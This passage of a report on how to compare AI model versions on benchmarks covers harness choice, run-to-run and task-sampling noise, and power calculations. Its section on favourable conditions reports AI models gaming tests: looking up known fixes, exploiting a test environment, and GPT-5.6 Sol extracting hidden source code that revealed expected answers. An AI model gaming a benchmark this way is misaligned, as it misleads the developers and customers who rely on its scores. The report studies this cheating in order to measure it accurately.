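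The new limits still affect some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the maximum response length. The maintainers say that a setting allowing longer responses, which they had not switched on, might have helped. If a successor to Sonnet 5 wrote more briefly, part of its measured gain could come from staying within the length limit. That would benefit customers with the same limit, but it would be little evidence that the new model reasons better.

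Version 4.0 also introduced a numbering system that tells users what to do with their old results:

| Part of the version number that changes | Typical changes | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0 to 4.0) | Tasks, prompts, tools or resources | Run the models again |
| Second (4.0 to 4.1) | Corrections to the grader | Grade the saved work again |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation and other details | Keep the results |

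The move from 3.0 to 4.0 falls in the first row, because it changed the resources, removed eight tasks and fixed 19 others. This system takes less effort than refusing every comparison across versions, since correcting a grader does not change what the model did. It works only if testers have saved the models' work as well as their scores.

### The same harness or the best harness

Testers disagree about whether every model should use the same harness. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a uniform set-up for all models, chosen to keep the comparison fair. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 3.0 instead listed pairs of models and harnesses, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex at 34.4% and Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code at 33.8%. Because the harnesses differ as well as the models, the 0.6-point gap doesn't show which model is better.

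ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a harness can affect results. Its games come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. The benchmark's creator, ARC Prize, tested Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

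| Reasoning level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The most widely shared scores were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an apparent gain of 92 points. But Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW, which had itself published the mixed comparison, later pointed out that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. The gain is still about 55 points, so Astra is clearly better at these games. If the true gain had been two points, the same mistake would have made it look large.

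Sol would probably have scored higher in the second harness too. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that turning on the same two features raised Sol's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Subtracting that 38.3% from Astra's 99.9% would be wrong, however, because Astra's score comes from a different, semi-private set of games.

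OpenAI argues that testers should use these features because it trains and sells its models with them. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to keep working out the game again. OpenAI gains from higher scores, but its point is reasonable because a customer using Codex would not face that handicap. ARC Prize's case for a shared interface is also reasonable, because it lets readers compare models from different companies. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

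Running both versions in an identical harness suits a claim about the model itself, but a claim about what customers will get calls for the best harness available. The best harness also matters more for ruling out a dangerous capability, since a malicious user can build one. The old version needs the best available harness too, or the test will exaggerate what the new release adds. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level.

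If the new version comes with a new harness, the tester can run both models in both harnesses. Comparing the models within each harness shows how much of the gain comes from the model. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 in both Cursor and Claude Code. Sonnet 5 in Cursor produced working code on 63.1% of tasks, and the only combination it outranked was Fable 5 in Claude Code, so Fable 5 beat Sonnet 5 in Cursor but lost to it in Claude Code. When the order reverses, the developer should report both results, because an average would hide the reversal.

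Unequal tuning can bias the comparison even when the harness is the same. Engineers often adjust prompts and tools until a new version works well, then run the old one without the same care. If they report the new version's best score from five equally good prompts but test the old version only once, the new version has more chances to get a lucky score. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points between repeated runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, taking the best of five scores would make the new version appear about 1.7 points better on average, even if it were no better.

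METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, separates tuning from testing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff first try each new model on a small set of development tasks, where they choose a harness and fix spurious failures. They then run the model on a larger, separate set. This keeps them from fitting the harness to the test tasks, but it does not ensure that every model gets equal tuning effort. To ensure that, a developer has to give both versions the same number of trial settings and hours of work. Unequal effort can also favor the old version, because a harness engineers have refined around it for months may hold the new one back.

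### When the conditions favour the newer version

Identical conditions can still inflate a gain if the newer model is better at exploiting a flaw in the test. Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that programmers fixed years ago, so the solution is often on the web or in the project's saved history. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes how the coding company Cursor built a stricter harness that removes this history and blocks nearly all internet access. Cursor then compared scores on SWE-bench Multilingual in its standard and strict harnesses:

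| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but only 6.0 in the strict one. Its lead over its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.7, shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.6. Composer 2.5 beats Opus 4.6 in the standard harness but loses to it in the strict one. Both models in each comparison used the same harness, so checking that the conditions matched would not have revealed that the results depend on the harness.

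Looking up a known fix probably explains much of the fall, but perhaps not all of it, because the strict harness also prevents honest uses of the web, such as reading documentation. Stronger evidence of lookup comes from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Cursor used an AI model to examine 731 attempts by Opus 4.8, and that model classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved rather than worked out. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt, since the model being tested tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

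Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding tool and its own model, and the article recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Cursor also reported that its Composer 2.5 had the largest fall of any model in the study on SWE-bench Pro, at 20.7 points. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from another developer, Poolside, gives a similar account. One of Poolside's models jumped by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend of training, with no matching improvement on other benchmarks. The cause was an exploit in the test environment.

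Testers also need one rule for scoring such behaviour. METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in its usual harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

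| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The Decoder noted that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached at least 16 hours, so Sol is behind that baseline under one rule and far ahead under another. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

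Counting cheating as failure makes sense when a developer claims an improvement, because it denies credit for answers the model did not work out. It is less cautious when the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability, because it can understate the ability of a model that cheated but might have been able to solve the task honestly. Running both versions again with the exploit closed is better than any scoring rule. If that is impossible, reviewers should search both versions' attempts for cheating with equal care, because otherwise the version they examine more closely will lose more points.

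### Scores from before and after a revision

A tester can match all the conditions and still go wrong by combining scores from before and after a change in the calculation. METR discovered such a problem in its own time horizons, which come from a curve fitted to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. METR (2026) explains that its fitting program mistakenly penalised large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. This tended to shift the 50% point, making the estimated horizons too long for strong models and too short for weak ones.

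METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that Claude Opus 4.6 was first listed at about 14.5 hours. Its corrected value was 11 hours 59 minutes. If an equally capable model had arrived the next day, it would also have scored about 12 hours, and anyone using the old figure as the baseline would have reported a 17% decline. A reader could not have corrected all the old scores with a single conversion factor, because the error differed between models in both size and direction.

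METR did not have to run any model again for this correction, because it could fit the new curve to the attempts it had already recorded. Adding tasks does require new runs, because an older model has no results on the added tasks until somebody tests it on them. METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. Removing tasks requires no new runs, but the tester still has to remove them for both models. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

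## Measuring the noise in the difference between two versions

Even when two versions run under identical conditions, the difference between their scores contains two kinds of chance error. Run-to-run noise arises because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Task-sampling noise arises because the benchmark contains only a sample of similar tasks, and a different sample might have suited one version better. Testers need to know the size of each because repeating the runs reduces only the first, while adding tasks reduces both.

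Run-to-run noise can be large, especially for agents. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, reports that one agent's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs that began from the same state. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so results were mixed on more than a third of the tasks. A small difference early in a run can decide the outcome. Another model attempted the same programming task twice, and its first 93 tokens were identical. In one attempt it then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

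Task-sampling noise exists even if a model never changes its answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right. A different set of 100 questions would typically change a model's count by about five, so a lead of two is weak evidence that one model is better. Rerunning the same questions would not reveal this noise. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports a standard deviation below 0.5 points across three runs of one model, but warns against using that figure to compare models because the reruns keep the same questions.

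### How the two kinds of noise add up

Let a be the chance that the new version solves a particular task on one attempt, and b the chance that the old version does. Both vary from task to task. For one attempt by each model, the law of total variance splits the variance of the difference into two parts:

total variance = Var(a − b) + average of [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)]

The first part is task-sampling noise, which measures how much the new version's true advantage varies between tasks. The second is run-to-run noise, which is largest for tasks a model solves about half the time and zero for tasks it always or never solves. If each model attempts each of N tasks K times, the standard error of the difference is the square root of

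{Var(a − b) + average of [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / K} / N

K divides only the second part, because a hundred attempts at an unusually easy task do not make it more typical. N divides both.

Pairing works on the first part:

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is large when the two models tend to fail the same tasks, so subtracting it removes the variance due to shared task difficulty. It is zero when the models are tested on separate task sets. Pairing results by task does not cancel run-to-run noise, because that noise is independent between the two models.

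Suppose that two models each solve 70% of 500 tasks and that half of each model's variance comes from differences between tasks. Suppose also that their chances of solving each task have a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for close relatives. The standard error of the difference is then:

| Attempts per task | Separate sets of 500 tasks | The same 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |
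| 2 | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 2.1 points | 0.9 points |
| No limit | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |

Pairing alone reduces the standard error from 2.9 points to 2.1, and so do ten attempts without pairing. Together they reduce it to 0.9. The last 0.6 points come from real differences in what the two versions are good at, and only adding more tasks can reduce that part of the error.

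Miller advises adding attempts per task until the run-to-run variance, divided by the number of attempts K, is much smaller than the task-sampling variance. In his example of a single model whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two attempts cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Extra attempts reduce the variance by a larger fraction in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the task-sampling noise. Miller says that pairing itself cuts the variance by a third when the correlation is 0.5 and there is no run-to-run noise, but those inputs imply a cut of half.

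For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, a tester can avoid repeated attempts. Miller recommends scoring each answer by the probability the model assigns to the correct choice, which removes run-to-run noise. This does not work for agents or for models that reason before answering.

### Estimating both parts from the results

The tester needs the result of every attempt, with at least two attempts per task, and can then estimate both parts in five steps:

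1. For each model, make a table with one row per task and one column per attempt, and enter 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
2. Average each row to get the model's solve rate on that task, then subtract the old version's rate from the new version's. The mean of the N differences is the measured gain.
3. Calculate the variance of those N differences, S. The standard error of the gain is √(S/N), which already includes both kinds of noise.
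4. For every row, multiply the solve rate by one minus the solve rate, then by K/(K − 1). Average the results for each model and add the two averages. The sum, R, is the run-to-run variance for one attempt by each model.
5. Subtract R/K from S. The remainder, T, is the task-sampling variance.

Suppose a test with 500 tasks and five attempts per task gives S = 0.10 and R = 0.30. The standard error of the gain is then 1.4 points. Doubling the attempts to ten would reduce the standard error to 1.2 points. R/K is 0.06, so T is 0.04, and even unlimited attempts would leave a standard error of 0.9 points. A tester who needs a standard error of half a point therefore needs more tasks.

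Skipping the subtraction in step 5 can badly distort the estimate of task-sampling noise. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, by sampling five attempts per problem from about a thousand real ones. Without the subtraction, the estimates were off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled problems, because the leftover run-to-run noise does not shrink as the number of tasks grows.

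Many testers instead estimate run-to-run noise from the spread of the total scores, but five runs give only five totals. The task-by-task method in step 4 uses far more information. In Wang's simulation of 100 tasks and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the task-by-task estimate, so its typical error was about 22 times as large.

### What Wang found across many benchmarks

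Wang applied this decomposition to more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of results on individual questions. For each benchmark, Wang compared every model with every other and plotted the standard error of each difference, leaving out pairs whose scores were too far apart for the difference to be in doubt. Comparing all pairs shows whether one noise level fits most comparisons on a benchmark and which pairs are exceptions.

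One noise level fit most benchmarks. With one attempt per task, the standard error of a paired difference was close to the standard error of a single model's score. A model that solves 70% of 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.0 points, so another model tested on the same tasks needs a lead of about 4.0 points to be significantly better. With separate task sets, it would need 5.7 points. Readers can apply this rule to published scores without seeing results for individual tasks.

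Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which most tasks are either easy or hard for both systems. The chance a of solving a task follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the overall score. Each model's run-to-run variance on a task, a(1 − a), then averages p(1 − p)/2. For two equally good models, these variances add up to p(1 − p), which is the total variance of one model's result on a task. If the models also tend to solve the same tasks, task sampling adds little variance.

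Run-to-run noise was usually larger than task-sampling noise in these paired comparisons. On MATH500, the task-sampling part of the standard error was typically less than half the run-to-run part. Repeated attempts can therefore make an existing benchmark much more sensitive. Wang gives approximate figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

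| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Lead needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many attempts | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many attempts | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The benefit can be even greater for two versions of the same model. Wang reanalysed an experiment in which researchers trained two models from the same starting point and tested both on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified throughout training. One model consistently scored higher, but the difference was not significant in an unpaired analysis. In a paired analysis with one attempt per task, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. When Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the model during training), the gap rose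 to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging removed most of the noise because the noise from task sampling was only about a sixth of the noise from run-to-run variation. Since the models were still changing, the result applies to a stretch of training rather than to any one checkpoint.

These findings come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, and Wang has not checked whether they hold for other kinds of scores. The analysis also ignores relationships between questions. The rule of thumb fails on multiple-choice tests when models score close to what guessing would give, and the balance between the two kinds of noise depends on the settings. A developer with its own results should run the five steps above instead of relying on the rule.

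An average score measures how well a model does on a typical attempt. Wang imagines one model that has a 10% chance of solving any task and another that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. The first averages 10% and the second 50%. But someone who can retry many times and recognise a correct answer would eventually solve every task with the first model and only half with the second. A tester who wants to rule out a dangerous capability should therefore also report how many tasks each version solves at least once.

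### Why lowering the temperature is a poor shortcut

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove run-to-run noise. In the example with evenly spread chances of success, the task-sampling variance is 1/12 and the run-to-run variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always solves the tasks it would usually solve and always fails the others. This removes the run-to-run variance but triples the task-sampling variance to 1/4. The total variance for one attempt is unchanged, and further attempts no longer reduce it.

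Setting the temperature to zero does not make real systems fully repeatable. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested a coding agent with and without feedback from a simulated user, who stepped in only after a first attempt had failed. The first attempts in the two conditions were therefore the same test run twice. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. Even if those changes were independent, the two overall scores would typically differ by about 1.1 percentage points without any change to the model.

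A lower temperature can also change the ability being measured, and it doesn't always reduce noise. In one harness, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.0 point in both cases.

### Related questions and repeated attempts

The formulas so far assume that the benchmark's tasks are independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about one text or the same problem translated into several languages. A model that misunderstands the text will probably get several of those questions wrong, so ten questions about one text provide less information than ten questions about ten different texts.

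Miller deals with this by calculating clustered standard errors. The tester first subtracts the average gain from the difference on each task and adds up the results within each cluster, meaning each group of related tasks. The standard error is then

(1/N) × √(sum of the squared cluster totals)

If the differences within a cluster tend to go in the same direction, they build up to a large total, and squaring makes it count heavily. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. Miller measured the effect on single-model scores from Anthropic models:

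| Benchmark | Structure | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 questions on 588 texts | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | 250 problems, 2,500 questions across languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 questions on 1,045 texts | 0.46 | 0.51 |

On DROP, the clustered standard error is three times as large as the unclustered one, so the 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The effect of clustering on a paired difference may be smaller, because a confusing text can lower both versions' scores. But a new version that handles one kind of text better may gain on a whole cluster at once, so the tester should still cluster the differences.

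Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, reanalysed 52,104 attempts by 26 agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Resampling whole tasks with all their attempts showed that 24 of the 25 adjacent pairs in the ranking were too close to distinguish. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%. Treating every attempt as independent made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been.

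A simplified case shows where that factor of two can come from. Let r be the share of an agent's variance that lies between tasks. The post estimates r at between 0.5 and 0.8. With K attempts per task, the correct standard error of the agent's score is larger than the one for independent attempts by a factor of

√(1 + (K − 1) × r)

With five attempts per task and a correlation of r = 0.75 between attempts at the same task, the standard error is twice what it would be if the attempts were independent. For an agent that scores 65% on 89 tasks, it rises from 2.3 points to 4.5. The 2.3-point figure is too low because it treats the 445 attempts as 445 separate tasks, which counts each easy or hard task five times.

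The high values of r describe single agents, so they don't contradict Wang's finding that run-to-run noise is usually the larger part of the noise in the difference between two agents. Most of the variance between tasks comes from difficulty that agents share, and this cancels when two agents attempt the same tasks.

The post is anonymous and not peer-reviewed, though others can check the public data it used. It calls the 23% of all pairs without a significant difference "statistically equivalent", which goes too far because a comparison on 89 tasks could easily miss a real gap of several points. The data also predate the repairs in version 2.1, on which Terminal-Bench (2026) found that Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code improved by 12.1%.

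The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% and Fable 5 at 83.1%, with margins of 2.2 and 2.0 points. If r is again 0.75, five attempts at each of 89 tasks would give a 95% margin of about 1.7 points from run-to-run noise alone, and about 7 points with task-sampling noise included. The published margins are much closer to the first figure, so they probably leave out task-sampling noise. Wang criticizes the intervals in the benchmark's original paper for the same omission. Neither margin describes the difference between the two agents, so comparing them requires their results on each task.

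### Which noise matters for which claim

The right standard error depends on what the developer wants to claim. The first two claims in this table match NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy:

| Claim about the new version | Noise that matters | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| It does better on these exact tasks | Run-to-run | More attempts |
| It does better on tasks like these | Run-to-run and task-sampling | More attempts and more tasks |
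| Its training method produces better models | Both, plus variation between training runs | More training runs as well |

The first claim suits a company that wants to automate a fixed list of jobs and has tested the model on all of them. The standard error is then √(R/KN), which leaves out task-sampling noise. In the example with 500 tasks and five attempts at each, it is 1.1 points, compared with 1.4 points for a claim about similar tasks. A measured gain of 2.5 points would be significant for the tested tasks but not for similar ones. NIST points out that the usual standard error formula gives intervals that are too wide for a claim about a fixed set of tasks.

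Claims about dangerous capabilities usually need to hold beyond the tasks in the test, because a malicious user will not choose those tasks. Advice about repeated runs can mislead here. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend about nine runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement at their median noise level, but their calculation covers only run-to-run noise. Nine runs could establish a two-point gain on their 500 tasks without establishing it for other software bugs.

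NIST also describes a statistical model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. It gives narrower intervals for claims about similar tasks but requires more assumptions. All of these methods treat the benchmark's tasks as a fair sample of the tasks that matter, so none can correct for an unrepresentative benchmark.

### Variation between training runs

A random seed sets a model's starting values and often the order of its training data, so two copies of the same model trained with different seeds will score differently. Customers comparing two released versions can ignore this, because they will use those particular models. It matters to researchers who want to know whether a new training method caused the improvement, because the new model may just have had a lucky seed.

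Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten language models with seven billion parameters each. The models differed only in their starting values, and even the order of the training data was the same. The last column of this table converts the study's 95% intervals into standard errors:

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from the finite set of questions |
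|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

Madaan and colleagues describe the variation between seeds as generally well below the 95% interval. But that interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the comparison makes the seeds seem less important than they are. When both are expressed as standard deviations, the seeds cause more variation than the choice of questions on 5 of the study's 14 benchmark versions. The models were small by current standards, and varying the data order as well would probably have increased the spread.

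More recent experiments disagree about how much results vary between seeds. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained models with three seeds for each method and found standard deviations of at most 0.66 points in the average score across seven tasks. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the variation between seeds was about twice the sampling error of 3.4 points on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The researchers had been attributing differences smaller than this variation to their training methods. A developer therefore has to measure the variation in its own training rather than use a figure from another project.

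Adding tasks to a benchmark does not remove the noise from training seeds, because one seed affects a model's results on all tasks at once. If the standard deviation between seeds is one point, a comparison of two methods with one model each has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, however large the benchmark. With five models for each method, that minimum falls to 0.6 points. Most developers could not afford to train their largest model five times, so they usually have to test training methods on smaller models and assume the result carries over.

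## Calculating the smallest gain a test can detect

Before running a comparison, a developer can calculate the smallest gain it could detect. If the models attempt separate sets of tasks, distinguishing a 72% success rate from a 70% one takes about 8,100 tasks per model. If they attempt the same tasks, the number needed depends heavily on how often both succeed or both fail on a task, which the developer has to estimate before the new model exists.

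### The paired formulas

The formulas for the required number of tasks and the minimum detectable gain are

N = 7.85 × V / d²

minimum detectable gain = 2.80 × √(V / N)

N is the number of tasks that both models attempt, and d is the true gain that the test should detect, written as a fraction, so two points is 0.02. V is the variance, from task to task, of the difference between the two models' results. The constants are the same as for separate task sets. When each model attempts each task once,

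V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of tasks that the models solve, and ρ is the correlation between their results. The correlation is zero if one model's success on a task doesn't help predict the other's, and close to one if they nearly always succeed and fail together.

Suppose the old model solves 70% of tasks, the new one solves 72%, and ρ is 0.5. The first two terms of V add to 0.412 and the third subtracts 0.206, so V is 0.206. Detecting the two-point gain then takes about 4,040 tasks, half as many as with separate sets. If the developer has only 500 tasks, the minimum detectable gain is 5.7 points, and the test would detect the true two-point gain only about 17% of the time.

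Kotawala checked the formula on three pairs of open models with gaps of 6 to 10 points. For each pair, Kotawala calculated the required number of questions, drew 1,000 random samples of that size from real benchmark questions, and tested each sample for significance. Between 80% and 83% of the tests were significant, close to the planned 80%. With a fifth fewer questions, about 70% were significant.

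A tester can easily get the wrong answer from a calculator designed for separate samples. For models that solve 65% and 60% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.3, the paired formula gives 1,028 tasks. Kotawala reports that three common formulas and calculators give 736 per model before any allowance for pairing. A user who multiplies 736 by 1 − ρ gets 515, half the correct number, because the 736 covers the chance error in only one of the two scores. A tester can check a calculator's output against the formula for separate sets, which gives about 1,470 per model, 70% of which is the right answer. A test with half the required tasks has a power of about 51% instead of 80%. Kotawala does not claim that anyone has made this mistake in published work on language models.

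### Discordant tasks and McNemar's test

With one attempt per task, the results of a paired comparison fit into a table with four cells. These are the expected counts for the example with 500 tasks:

| | Old model solves | Old model fails |
|---|---|---|
| New model solves | 303 | 57 |
| New model fails | 47 | 93 |

The new model's two-point gain comes entirely from the 104 discordant tasks, which only one of the two models solves. The new model solves 57 of them and the old model solves the other 47, a difference of 10 out of 500 tasks.

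McNemar's test, the standard significance test for results of this kind, uses only the discordant tasks. If the two models were equally good, each discordant task would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With W wins and L losses for the new model, the test statistic is

(W − L)² / (W + L)

The gap is significant at the 5% level if the squared difference between the two models' wins, divided by the number of discordant tasks (those only one model solves), exceeds 3.84, the square of 1.96. In the example it is 100/104, or 0.96, so the gap is not significant. With 104 discordant tasks, the new model would have to win by about 62 to 42, a lead of four percentage points. With 4,040 tasks in total, the expected score is 457 to 376, which gives 7.9, roughly the square of 2.80.

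V is the share of discordant tasks minus d². For a small gain d² is negligible, so a tester can put the share of discordant tasks directly into the formulas:

| Correlation | Discordant tasks | Tasks needed to detect 2 points | Minimum detectable gain with 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 8,080 | 8.0 points |
| 0.5 | 21% | 4,040 | 5.7 points |
| 0.8 | 8% | 1,620 | 3.6 points |
| 0.9 | 4% | 810 | 2.5 points |
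| 0.95 (the maximum) | 2% | 385 | 1.8 points |

In the last row, the new model solves everything the old one does and 2% more.

Real pairs of models vary nearly as much. On MMLU-Pro, calme-3.1-78b leads CalmeRys-78B-Orpo by 1.7 points, and the two disagree on 3% of questions. Reflection-70B leads Arcee-Blitz by 1.9 points, but they disagree on 26%. Kotawala calculates that detecting the first gap takes 778 questions and detecting the second takes 5,787. A light update of an existing model may therefore be much easier to test than a newly trained model with the same gain. This advantage shrinks for agents, because run-to-run noise makes even two runs of the same model disagree on some tasks.

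### Estimating the inputs before the new model exists

The developer can measure the old model's score directly, but the correlation or, equivalently, the share of discordant tasks is harder to determine. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* describes three ways to estimate it.

One way to estimate how often two models will agree on a test is to compare them on a separate set of similar questions. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the agreement rates of pairs of models on the validation questions and on the test questions had a correlation of 0.99. A developer can similarly compare an early checkpoint of the new model with the old model on a few tasks.

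Developers can also estimate the share of discordant tasks from earlier pairs of models. For tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the baseline's accuracy and the size of the gap explained 97% of the variation in how often two models agreed. Past results were less useful for predicting the size of the next gain, where the same kind of statistical model explained only 69% of the variation. A developer that has kept the task-by-task results of its last few releases can calculate the share of discordant tasks for each successive pair and use a value near the top of the range.

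Without a pilot or past results, the developer has to use a default value from the middle of the plausible range. In the paper, one such default gave minimum detectable gains very similar to those from past results.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the share of discordant tasks. If 21 of 100 tasks are discordant, the true share could be from about 13% to 29%, so the full test could need between 2,500 and 5,700 tasks. The pilot's estimate of the gain is even less reliable, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. A model that is truly two points better could easily score six points ahead or two behind. The developer should use the pilot to estimate the variance and set the target gain some other way.

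### Choosing the gain to look for

The target gain should come from the decision the test will inform. Suppose a company spends $10 of staff time on every task its model fails, and the new model costs 20 cents more per task. Switching pays only if the new model solves at least two more tasks in a hundred, so the target is two points. If the price difference were 50 cents, the target would rise to five points and the required number of tasks would fall from 4,040 to about 625.

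For a dangerous capability, the smallest gain a test must detect depends on the score at which the developer would act. If the developer would add safeguards once a model solved 75% of a set of tasks, and the reference model solves 70%, the test must be able to detect a gain of five percentage points.

Past gains can show whether a test is worth running. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, examined 4,004 comparisons of machine-translation systems at Microsoft, in which people rated translations from 0 to 100. For English to French, the comparisons could reliably detect a difference of 3.8 points, but the median difference between systems was 1.2. They recommend a budget large enough that any difference the test would miss is too small to matter in practice, though they acknowledge that budgets often don't allow this. A developer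 with a smaller budget can still run the test, but should state the minimum detectable gain in advance so that nobody mistakes a non-significant result for evidence of no change.

### Buying tasks or buying runs

When each model attempts each task K times, V becomes

V = T + R/K

T is the task-sampling variance and R is the run-to-run variance for one attempt by each model. Suppose that repeated runs in a pilot split the 0.206 in the example into T = 0.03 and R = 0.176:

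| Runs per task | Minimum detectable gain with 500 tasks | Tasks needed to detect 2 points | Total runs per model to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 points | 4,040 | 4,040 |
| 2 | 4.3 points | 2,320 | 4,640 |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 1,280 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 2.7 points | 930 | 9,300 |
| 20 | 2.5 points | 760 | 15,200 |
| No limit | 2.2 points | 590 | No limit |

Ten runs per task cut the minimum detectable gain on 500 tasks by more than half, but even unlimited runs would not bring it down to two points. To detect a two-point gain, the developer needs at least 590 tasks. Each model would have to attempt every task about 300 times with 600 tasks, but only nine times with 1,000.

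For the same number of runs, adding tasks is always at least as good as repeating them. Doubling the benchmark from 500 to 1,000 tasks lowers the minimum detectable gain from 5.7 points to 4.0, while running the 500 tasks twice lowers it to 4.3. A developer with a large benchmark should therefore run every suitable task once before repeating any.

Repeated runs make sense when good tasks are expensive. The number of runs per task that reaches a given sensitivity at the lowest cost is

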